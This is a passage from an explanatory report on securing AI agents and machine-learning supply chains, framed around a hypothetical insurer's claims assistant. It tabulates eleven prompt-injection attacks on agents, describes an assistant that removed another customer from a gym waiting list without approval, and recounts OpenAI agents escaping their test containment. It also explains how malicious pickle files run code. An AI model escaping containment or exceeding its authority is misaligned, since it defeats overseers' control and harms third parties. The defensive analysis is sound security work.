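4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with the security policy, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

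Hostile text can change a value but cannot add a step, because the privileged model never receives the text and the quarantined model cannot act on it. If a changed value would send private data to the wrong person, the fourth step should catch it, provided someone has written a suitable policy.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence, a loss of about one task in twelve. Two of the guardrails that Nasr and colleagues tested reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's task completion far more on the same benchmark, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different set-ups. CaMeL is better suited to jobs whose steps can be written down in advance. Most insurance claims fit this description, but an agent looking for the cause of a software fault often cannot know its third step until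 it has seen the result of the second.

### Eleven attacks by the principle they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests its four principles against eleven real attacks on agents. It adds a fifth principle, that designers should expect people to make mistakes, such as approving a request they don't understand. All eleven attacks violated information-flow control. The table shows what else went wrong in each.

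| System | Result of the attack | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails and other data leaked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | The agent's files opened to the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | Stored credentials leaked | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Credentials and private files leaked | Least privilege |
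| Claude Code | Secret keys leaked | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix, against agents that operate a computer | Attacker's commands ran | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details leaked | Human error |
| ChatGPT's memory | Later conversations leaked | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Attacker's commands ran on a developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Account taken over | Complete mediation |
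| Terminal DiLLMa, against command-line tools | Unauthorised actions in the user's terminal | Complete mediation |

Excessive permissions are the most common of these, followed by missing checks (three attacks), weak tamper resistance (two) and human error (two). These counts are somewhat uncertain because the paper's discussion also lists excessive permissions as a cause of the attack on ChatGPT's memory, and missing checks and weak tamper resistance as causes of the attack on Cursor.

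The table is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. Ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, which is also among the paper's listed affiliations. Most of them involve stolen data, so a high score for information flow is unsurprising. The analysis is also retrospective. Nobody rebuilt the eleven products with the missing protections and attacked them again, so the claim that these principles would have stopped the attacks is plausible but untested.

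### Agent identity and short-lived credentials

A reference monitor can only apply the right policy if it can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Many organisations make this impossible by giving the agent an employee's login. In *Back to the Future*, an August post for NIST, Fisher (2026) argued that agents should have their own identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, NIST warned that shared logins, permanent access tokens and overly broad access would bring back vulnerabilities that identity specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

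The Five Eyes guidance illustrates the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent. Its owner gives it wide access to the company's finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because everything appears in the logs as the work of a trusted agent.

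To avoid this, the guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and that systems refuse any unregistered agent or key. Credentials should expire when the job is finished, and a central policy decision point should check every request. In the insurer's case, an identity server could issue the assistant a token for each claim. The token is a digitally signed statement naming the agent, the claim, the permitted actions and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away. The payment service checks the signature, the time and the claim before acting. Someone who stole the token could misuse only that claim for a few minutes, whereas a stolen permanent password would give access to every claim until somebody noticed.

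Tokens move part of the risk to the key that signs them. In September 2026, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalised guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). To illustrate the risk, NIST used a case in which foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026). The guidelines cover how to guard signing keys, how long tokens should last, how to cancel them, and how to stop a thief from reusing them. They apply to automated services in general, so an organisation can use them for agents without waiting for a separate standard.

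A dedicated standard is still some way off. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include separating an agent's permissions from its decisions and logging its actions where it cannot alter the log. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

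### Policies, labels and approvals

A reference monitor needs exact rules, but people usually give instructions in ordinary language. The insurer's manual might say "pay reasonable repair bills promptly and refer anything suspicious". No program can test directly for "reasonable" or "suspicious". A perfect translation of the manual *N* into a formal policy *P* would have to give the same answer in every situation:

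*P* permits action *a* in state *s* if and only if *N* permits *a* in *s*

Nobody can verify this mechanically, because *N* is ambiguous. If a language model writes the policy or judges each request, the trusted computing base includes a component that an attacker may be able to fool, which the design was supposed to avoid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliable translation as an unsolved research problem.

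Writing the rules is much harder for some systems than for others. Two people at the insurer could write the payment rules in an afternoon because the assistant repeats a few tasks. The owner of a general-purpose assistant that books travel one day and edits a spreadsheet the next would need a new policy for each task. The location of the check also matters. A firewall can detect that the assistant has contacted the mail server, but not that the message contains another customer's medical report. Detecting that requires a check at the email tool itself.

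Labels are hard to use with language models because no one can yet say reliably which of the documents a model has read influenced a given sentence. A cautious system therefore has to attach every document's label to all of the output. After an assistant has handled twenty claims in one session, only people entitled to see all twenty files may read anything it writes, so it can no longer write to any customer. Starting a fresh session for each claim solves this for the insurer, but it does not help an analyst whose job is to compare the twenty claims.

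Researchers are trying to make labels more precise. One idea is to remove a document from the input and see whether the model's action changes. Another is to estimate how much information about each document the output contains. In the meantime, systems need controlled exceptions, such as permission to release one figure from a confidential file. A digital signature can help justify an exception by showing who wrote a document, although it doesn't show that the document is safe.

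Many developers let a person decide the difficult cases, which works only if there are few of them. A clerk who needed 30 seconds to examine each of 400 requests a day properly would spend three hours and 20 minutes on approvals. In practice, people start clicking "yes" without examining the requests. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's August post, reports that NIST compares this to the fatigue of people who receive too many login prompts on their phones. Relying heavily on approvals also weakens accountability, because the record shows that a person agreed to something they may not have read.

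NIST's post describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. The Five Eyes guidance adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For the insurer, it would make sense to let small payments through automatically and have the clerk review only large or irreversible ones.

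All of these restrictions make agents less useful because, along with attacks, they block some legitimate work, such as following the instructions for an unfamiliar program. The Five Eyes agencies accept this loss of usefulness and go further, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until standards and testing methods mature. Under that advice, the insurer should probably not let its assistant issue payments yet, and many companies that already use agents for such work would have to stop.

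### Authenticated agents that misbehave

Proper identity checks do not reveal whether an agent is still doing its job. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on scientific supercomputers, where an agent typically inherits all the access of the researcher who started it. Hostile text in a shared data file can turn that access against the researcher. The agent can also leak data through its connection to its language model, because the network has to allow that connection.

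The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour for its task. The profile lists the files the agent may open, the network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, and which projects' data it must keep apart. Software on each machine monitors the agent's requests to the operating system and reports them to a central verifier. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to files, suspends it, or ends the job and cancels its credentials. In tests, it detected all four kinds of attack tried, usually in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work tested.

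In Li and colleagues' tests, fixed limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and AEGIS reached 100% only with the help of a list of known attack patterns. Li and colleagues present the limits as better than such lists, which attackers can evade by disguising what they send, but AEGIS might detect a smaller share of new attacks because its result depended on one. AEGIS also gathers evidence at intervals and responds to violations after they happen. This is useful against the slow theft of a large dataset, but a payment can go out in less than a second, so the insurer would still need a monitor that refuses the payment beforehand.

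An agent can exceed its authority without any attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant whose user had asked it to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had not explicitly approved either action. Better identification of the assistant would have helped the gym find out who was responsible, but preventing the damage would have required the booking system to check each change against the rules for the customer's account.

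### Whether containment can hold against capable models

Some critics doubt that these defenses will last, because they expect increasingly capable models to find flaws in whatever is supposed to confine them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a September 2026 article by the cryptographer Matthew Green for this objection and concedes that recent incidents have strengthened it.

Its main example is the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for these tests, so safety depended mostly on the surrounding system. The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

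The paper identifies three principles missing from OpenAI's containment. Complete mediation failed because a shared service could contact the internet on the agents' behalf without an adequate check. Information-flow control failed because agents in tests meant to be separate could communicate. Least privilege failed because access intended for one narrow purpose allowed much wider use of the network. The paper concludes that the containment was incomplete, but that the incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. It acknowledges that complete containment is difficult to build, especially around large, general-purpose services.

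This reply is reasonable, but after any escape, a defender of the principles can find one that the system failed to apply, so no escape could count as evidence against them. The principles are useful to the insurer only if its engineers can tell beforehand whether a particular system satisfies them.

The paper gives some grounds for thinking they can. Engineers can read an explicit policy and explain why it allowed or refused an action. They can check the policy and the monitor against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. And if they narrow the set of permitted actions from *A* to *B* ⊂ *A*, everything the old policy prohibited remains prohibited, as long as the monitor works correctly. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, since a change that blocks one attack may make another possible.

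These advantages are greatest when the boundary is small. The agents OpenAI was trying to contain needed to install software and run programs, so OpenAI had to connect them to complicated shared services. The insurer's most dangerous boundary is one payment service with four rules, and a competent engineer can examine all of it. A zero-day vulnerability in that service would still let a hijacked model through, however good the rules were, so the insurer has to test the service as carefully as it tests the model.

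## How testing from the development phase reduces exposure to zero-day attacks

Testers can look for unreported flaws in the payment service without knowing in advance what they are. They state what must never happen, such as a payment to an account that is not on record, and then try many thousands of inputs to see whether it happens. One common technique, called fuzzing, feeds a program random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it fail, so that testers can trace the failure to the flaw that caused it.

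Testers will miss some flaws, but those they find can be fixed before release, so attackers can't exploit them in the deployed system. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite an estimate that software has 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review. At those rates, a payment service of 5,000 lines would start with 15 to 100 bugs and have at most ten after review. The estimate is only a rough guide because it dates from 2004 and many bugs don't affect security.

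### The timeline of a flaw

Suppose the flaw is in a software package that the payment service uses. The table counts days from the service's release.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −90 | A programmer introduces the flaw |
| 0 | The insurer releases the service |
| 60 | An attacker finds the flaw |
| 200 | A researcher discloses it to the package's developers |
| 210 | The developers publish a fix |
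| 240 | The insurer installs the fix |

The exposure window *W* runs from release to installation, while the attacker's opportunity *A* starts only when he finds the flaw:

*W* = *t*(installed) − *t*(released) = 240 days

*A* = *t*(installed) − max(*t*(found by attacker), *t*(released)) = 180 days

The flaw is a zero-day for the first 140 of those 180 days. The developers know about it for the last 40, but the insurer is still exposed. More attackers may exploit the flaw during this period, since they can use a published fix to locate it.

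Installing the fix on the day it came out would have shortened the insurer's exposure by 30 days. If a tester had found the flaw on day 100, with the same delays for writing and installing the fix, the window would have closed on day 140, leaving the attacker 80 days instead of 180. If a tester had found the flaw early enough for it to be fixed before day 0, both *W* and *A* would have been zero.

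### Twenty flaws, of which testers find twelve

Now suppose the service has 20 flaws before release. Testers find 12 and the insurer fixes them, which leaves eight. Suppose also that attackers would have found five of the original 20 within a year. The number they can still use is

remaining = *a* − *o*

where *a* is the number attackers would have found (five) and *o* is how many of those the testers found first.

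Suppose a system has 20 flaws, of which testers find and fix 12 before deployment, and attackers would otherwise find five. If the two sets of discoveries are unrelated, attackers can still use an average of 5 × 8/20 = 2 flaws. That number may fall to zero if both groups find the easiest flaws, or remain at five if they look in different places.

That average makes the testing look better than it is if one flaw is enough to steal money. When the discoveries are unrelated, the probability that at least one of the attackers' five flaws survives is

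1 − C(12, 5)/C(20, 5) ≈ 95%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws from *n*. Testers would have to find 18 of the 20 to bring this down to 45%. Against a weaker attacker who would have found only one flaw, finding 12 is already enough to reduce the probability from 100% to 40%.

Containment makes testing more valuable. If an attack needs one particular flaw in each of two separate components, and testers miss 40% of the flaws in each, they miss both needed flaws only 16% of the time.

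### How long zero-days last and how often others find them

RAND's study is the best-known attempt to measure these quantities. Ablon and Bogart obtained records covering 2002 to 2016 from a private research group they call BUSBY, which Ablon describes in her conference slides as a proxy for a nation-state. The records cover 207 exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them. Ablon and Bogart count a vulnerability as a zero-day if no fix is public, so the study includes some that the software's maker already knew about.

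The vulnerabilities that BUSBY exploited became public an average of 6.9 years after it found them. A quarter became public in less than about 1.5 years, and a quarter took more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no type of vulnerability that reliably stayed secret longer than the others, though they had too little data to rule out such a difference. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so attackers needed little of that time to prepare.

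The rediscovery rate is the share of vulnerabilities in the group's stock that others found and published between regular checks. The median rate was 5.7% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. When the whole 14 years was treated as one interval, the rate was 40%.

The 5.7% figure probably underestimates the risk to a single vulnerability over a full year. If the risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would imply about 13% a year. Part of the difference arises because each yearly count includes vulnerabilities that the group had found only weeks or months earlier.

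Low rediscovery seems discouraging for testers because it suggests that two groups searching the same software mostly find different vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart suggest that secretive groups may look for different vulnerabilities from public researchers and use different techniques, such as reading code by hand instead of fuzzing. They also say that vulnerabilities may be either very numerous or very hard to find. For the insurer, removing 12 flaws would leave an attacker plenty to use if flaws are numerous, but each removal would be a real loss to him if they are few and hard to find.

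However, RAND's data cannot show how much testing before release achieves, because every vulnerability in the collection had already survived whatever tests the software's maker ran. Most of the easy flaws that testers and attackers would both have found were gone before BUSBY started looking, so the overlap during development could be much higher than 5.7%.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also objects that the study measures how often vulnerabilities become public, while the greater worry is how often an adversary finds one and keeps it secret. The collection is also small and may be unusual. Another RAND report puts the average life span of a vulnerability at about three years (1,115 days in enterprise IT infrastructure and 1,078 days in other IT infrastructure). It draws on a public catalogue, which leaves out vulnerabilities that are still secret, so the two reports don't necessarily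 conflict.

### What AI-assisted discovery has changed

BUSBY's researchers worked before language models could search code for flaws. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how well they could do this. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. The organisers planted flaws in the code, so they knew how many there were to find.

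DARPA reports that the finalists' systems found 86% of the planted flaws in August 2025, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The teams found 54 planted flaws, which is 86% of the 63 challenges listed in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, but 77% of the 70 planted flaws listed in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA also says that the systems patched 68% of the flaws they identified. They patched 43, which is 68% of the 63 challenges but about 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

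DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be demonstrating a flaw, patching one, assessing someone else's report or a combination of these. Computing and language models in the final cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws. The cost per flaw is probably more useful to an insurer planning a budget, and it is still low for a search of 54 million lines of code.

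The 18 real flaws are the best evidence that these systems can find zero-days, since nobody had planted them. Six were in C programs and 12 in Java. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java. According to ARPA-H, the maintainers of one program had found and patched one of the C flaws in parallel, so different groups can find the same flaw independently, though one case is too few to estimate how often this happens. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to search important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the scheme ended in March 2026.

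Even so, the insurer cannot assume that such a tool would find 77% or 86% of the flaws in its own payment service. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and outside a competition nobody knows the total number of flaws. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw, but in the timeline above, that speed would save less than ten of the 240 days. The insurer would still have to wait for someone to find the flaw, and would then have to install the fix.

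Attackers can use the same kind of tool, but the insurer has the code first and can search it before release. If both sides use similar models, they may also find more of the same flaws than RAND's groups did, which would make each test more valuable. Such overlap is plausible, but the competition did not measure it.

This advantage also shrinks over time. The share of planted flaws found more than doubled in a year, so an attacker next year may have a much better tool than the insurer's testers had at release. The 2025 results are already old. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment, which suggests that newer models can find ways through real systems without an outside attacker directing them. The insurer should therefore search its code again when better tools appear, even if the code hasn't changed.

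### Weaknesses that no patch removes

A patch for the payment service removes the flaw from every copy that receives it by replacing the faulty lines. Prompt injection has no such patch, although it was named in 2022. David C warns that filtering for known bad phrases doesn't fix it, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A hostile repair bill, like an altered photograph, is therefore a new example of a known weakness and not really a zero-day. If a tester writes a bill that fools the language model, the supplier can train the model on it, which may help the model resist that bill and similar ones. But the exposure window for prompt injection as a whole stays open until the insurer retires the model or blocks the model's route to something valuable.

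Testing a model is still useful, but the results call for a different response. Suppose a tester finds that some bills make the model enter £900 on the payment form when the bill says £600. Nobody can list every wording that has this effect, but the insurer can have ordinary code compare the amount on the form with the amount a clerk entered from the bill, and hold the payment if they differ. This check catches the error whatever wording caused it, including wordings the tester never tried.

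A supplier may also know about a weakness that its customers don't. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to tell the organisations that run their systems about any threat the developers cannot resolve. Those organisations must then tell their users. With this warning, the insurer can plan for the unresolved weakness before connecting the model to its payment service.

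### What to test at each stage

Official guidance increasingly asks for security work throughout development. The NCSC and CISA jointly issued *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) then extended NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. NIST says the document is for companies that produce models, build systems on them or buy those systems.

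ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published its requirements as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and as a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard builds on the 2023 guidelines. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its 13 principles cover design through disposal, and it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

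The design stage starts with threat modelling, in which the team lists what an attacker might want, which parts of the system they can reach, and what would stop them. ETSI recommends that this cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference, and requires the team to repeat it when a new setting introduces a new risk. Developers must also manage the risk from unnecessary functions. If the claims assistant only has to read text, a model that also accepts audio gives attackers an extra way in. At this stage, the insurer can remove that input, or the assistant's permission to open unrelated claims, by changing a diagram.

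The next step is to check the training data. ETSI requires these checks again whenever developers revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which includes a classifier that learns from newly settled claims. The insurer could hold back photographs from claims still under investigation and have a second investigator label a sample of the rest. But ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from. Recording the claim and date for each of the insurer's own photographs would help it find the affected part of the training set later.

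Once the classifier is trained, testers can attack it with altered photographs and look for signs of a backdoor. They should also check whether users could reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data from its outputs, which ETSI recommends that developers prevent. The insurer did not train the language model, but it can't rely only on the supplier's results, because ETSI requires organisations to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use.

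A model that passes tests on its own may still be dangerous once it has tools. Testers should send hostile bills through the complete system, using dummy accounts, and check whether any money moves. They should also call the payment service directly, as if they had already hijacked the model. This second test assumes the model will fail, so its result doesn't depend on how cleverly the testers write their bills. ETSI requires testing before deployment but only recommends independent testers. Independence matters, though, because the people who built a form with three fields may not think to test for a fourth.

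**The release decision.** Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. ETSI sets no maximum attack success rate and lets organisations choose controls in line with their own tolerance for risk. The insurer should write down its limits before it sees the results, or a looming launch date may influence them. A payment to an unregistered account could block release outright, because ordinary code should never allow one. For the language model, the insurer needs a limit on losses. If it expects 500 hostile bills a year, 0.2% of them succeed in tests, and a cap limits each loss to £500, the expected loss is

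500 × 0.002 × £500 = £500 a year

The insurer could accept that. Without the cap, the same success rate might be unacceptable, so the decision has to cover both the model and the system around it.

A pass applies only to the version tested. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model, with new security tests. It also recommends that developers offer previews and versioned interfaces, which would let the insurer test the supplier's next model before switching to it. Even a new sentence in the assistant's instructions or one more tool can invalidate an earlier result, so the insurer should keep every attack that once worked and rerun it after each change.

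### Whether early fixes are cheaper

Advocates of early testing often add that flaws found later cost far more to fix. The usual source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which charts costs on large projects rising about a hundredfold before delivery. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation of the effect to that book or related work. They also checked nine sources that a later report had listed as studies of the cost of errors, and found that only one used data from real projects.

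They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time by the minute. A coding error took a median of 10 minutes to fix if found in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, the last stage before delivery. Requirements errors took 13 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 in system testing. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The one exception was planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 when individual program units were tested, a threefold increase rather than a hundredfold one.

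These results make the general rule hard to defend, but they don't show that delay is harmless. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, which emphasises early reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. Most of the projects were small, with a median length of 61 days. Menzies and colleagues did not separate serious errors from trivial ones, and their data stop at delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixing an error on a large project costs more than 100 times as much after delivery as it does early on, although they did not supply the raw data.

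The insurer has good reason to test early even if repairs never get more expensive. Suppose a fix costs £100 at any time, but a flaw left in the released service has a 5% chance of causing a £20,000 loss before anyone repairs it. Finding the flaw after release then costs an extra £1,000 on average, all from the period when the service is exposed.

In machine learning, delay may in fact make repairs more expensive. If the insurer finds a poisoned photograph before training, it can delete one file. If it finds the photograph afterwards, it may have to retrain the classifier and repeat every test. This reasoning is plausible but lacks direct evidence. Menzies and colleagues timed fixes to conventional software such as banking systems and web portals, and BUSBY's vulnerabilities were also in conventional software. Neither study measured the cost of repairing a trained model or how long its weaknesses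 stay secret. Neither compared similar AI systems with and without testing before release, which would be necessary to find out how many successful attacks the testing prevents.

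## Checking models, training data and software packages before use

The insurer wrote its payment service but downloaded the language model and most of the software packages around it. It has to check the model and packages before first running them, because malicious code in a model file runs as soon as someone loads the model and can take over the computer. A program can often find such code by reading the file. Behaviour that the model learned from poisoned data is much harder to find, because it is stored in the model's parameters.

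### Why opening a model file can run a program

Pickle is the built-in way of saving objects in Python, the programming language that most machine-learning developers use. A pickle file contains a list of instructions that Python carries out one at a time to rebuild the object. Most instructions do harmless things, such as creating a list or putting a number in it. But one kind of instruction fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies.

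Developers have good reason to check saved models before loading them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a library whose saved models call the library's own function for reading parameters. An attacker can write a file that instead calls a function for running operating-system commands. The call happens during loading, before anyone has queried the model, and has all the permissions of the person who opened the file.

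Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no such instructions. The file starts with the name, shape, number type and position of each block of parameters, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The format cannot store an arbitrary Python object, so the code for the model's design has to come from somewhere else, usually a well-known library. If the supplier provides its own code, the insurer has to check it like any other program.

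Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later study covers only new repositories, so the two figures don't show how far overall use has fallen, but new models seem to use pickle much less. Even a model in safetensors may come with an old pickle copy, or with a small pickle file that records its training settings. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by choosing safetensors and deleting any pickle files that come with it.

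If a model is available only as a pickle file, a restricted loader can block calls to functions outside an approved list. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that PyTorch's loader would reject. Some libraries switch the protection off to keep their models working. Kellas and colleagues' own system, PickleBall, builds a separate approved list for each library by analysing its source code. In a test, both loaders blocked all 84 malicious models, but PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader.

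Restricted loaders can have flaws. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that, in versions before 2.6, malicious files could run code despite the restriction.

### What file scanners look for and what they miss

A scanner examines a model file without loading it. It unpacks the file, finds the pickle instructions, lists the functions they would fetch, and compares the names with lists of dangerous or safe functions. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a list of dangerous functions. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses a list of safe ones. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both. ModelScan also covers H5 and SavedModel, two formats common among Keras and TensorFlow users. ModelScan and Picklescan typically report a dangerous function without showing what the file does with it.

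Qin and colleagues tested these scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The percentages for flagged and missed files exclude files the scanner couldn't read. ModelScan missed seven of the 83 malicious files it could scan and couldn't scan another nine, so it failed to flag 16 of the 92, or 17%. All three older scanners failed to read seven malicious files that a machine-learning framework would have loaded. The insurer should therefore treat "could not scan" as a reason to reject a file.

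A list of dangerous functions, like a filter for hostile phrases, cannot cover everything. In Kellas and colleagues' earlier test, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious models. Five of the nine used functions not on its list, and three loaded further material that it could not inspect in advance.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, Picklescan would raise about 287 false alarms for every correct one at the rate shown, and DITTO about seven. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function for legitimate reasons. People who see enough of these warnings will start to ignore them.

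DITTO is designed to distinguish innocent uses from hostile ones. It lets the normal framework unpack the file, then steps through the pickle instructions without executing the sensitive ones, recording what each would have done. It discards the routine steps, which cuts the record from 2,995 entries to 404 on average. It then uses a language model to check whether the rest looks like ordinary loading.

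DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although these were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The language model also reads text that the attacker wrote, so DITTO is open to prompt injection. It still recognised an attack when Qin and colleagues added a note claiming that the operations were routine, but they describe this test as preliminary and did not try adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

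Scanners also need security updates. The software company Sonatype published four vulnerabilities in Picklescan in March 2025, and the software-security company JFrog published three more that December. The vulnerabilities let malicious files pass as clean, either because Picklescan read a file differently from the program that would load it or because its lists were incomplete. Picklescan's developers fixed them, but an organisation that had scanned its models with an older version would have to scan them again.

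### Malicious uploads and attacks on machine-learning software

In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran harmful code when loaded. One connected the victim's computer to an outside address, from which someone could control it. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged as unsafe. Kellas and colleagues describe other uploads that stole credentials or collected details of the victim's computer, and cite a study that found a fivefold yearly increase in the rate of malicious uploads. These counts may overstate the threat, because security researchers also upload demonstrations. Almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, so a buyer who insists on safetensors avoids most of them.

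Attackers can also tamper with the packages that load and train models. In December 2024, they took over part of the publishing process for Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, and released versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The harmful code was in the released package but not in the project's public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it. Free tools such as pip-audit find known flaws by comparing installed packages with a public list of vulnerabilities, but they would not have detected the Ultralytics attack until somebody reported it.

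The largest known case concerns Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work across many computers. Ray's control interface required no password, so anyone who could reach it could give Ray work to run. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, intended it only for trusted networks and disputed that the lack of a password was a vulnerability. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers since at least September 2023 to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though it did not claim that attackers had compromised them all.

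Scanning model files would not have protected the exposed Ray servers. Ray relied entirely on the surrounding network for security, as in NIST's airport example, where everyone in the boarding area is trusted. Many users removed that protection by connecting Ray to the internet. A login check on every request would have protected their servers even then.

### Notebooks, signatures and bills of materials

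Data scientists usually experiment in notebooks, documents that combine code, results and comments. These often contain real data, and a user may paste in a database password. Protect AI released NB Defense, a scanner for notebooks, as open-source software together with ModelScan. According to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023), NB Defense looks for passwords and other secrets, personal data, packages with known vulnerabilities, and code under restrictive licences. It works inside the notebook program or as a separate command that checks many notebooks at once. The insurer could run that command whenever someone uploads a notebook to its shared store, to catch a claimant's medical details before other staff copy them.

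Model signing addresses the separate risk that someone has swapped or altered a file on its way to the user. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one parameter changes, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The insurer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

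A valid signature doesn't show that a file's contents are safe. The publisher may be dishonest or may have trained the model on poisoned data. In the Ultralytics case, harmful versions came out of the project's own publishing process, so a signature made by that process would also have been valid.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. For a machine-learning system, it can include the base model, training datasets and packages, with the version of each. Two common standards for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, gained sections for machine learning in 2023 and 2024. Protect AI sells a platform that produces such a list, according to Help Net Security's *Protect AI introduces three open-source software tools designed to secure AI/ML environments*.

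The list can save time after a disclosure, though it prevents nothing by itself. If researchers announce that a public photo collection contains poisoned pictures, the insurer can use a complete list to find out the same afternoon whether its classifier learned from that collection. Without a list, the insurer has to ask everyone who worked on the classifier, some of whom may have left. An incomplete list can mislead, however. If a contractor added 2,000 photographs from that collection and told nobody, the insurer would wrongly conclude from the list that its classifier was unaffected.

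### Poisoned training data

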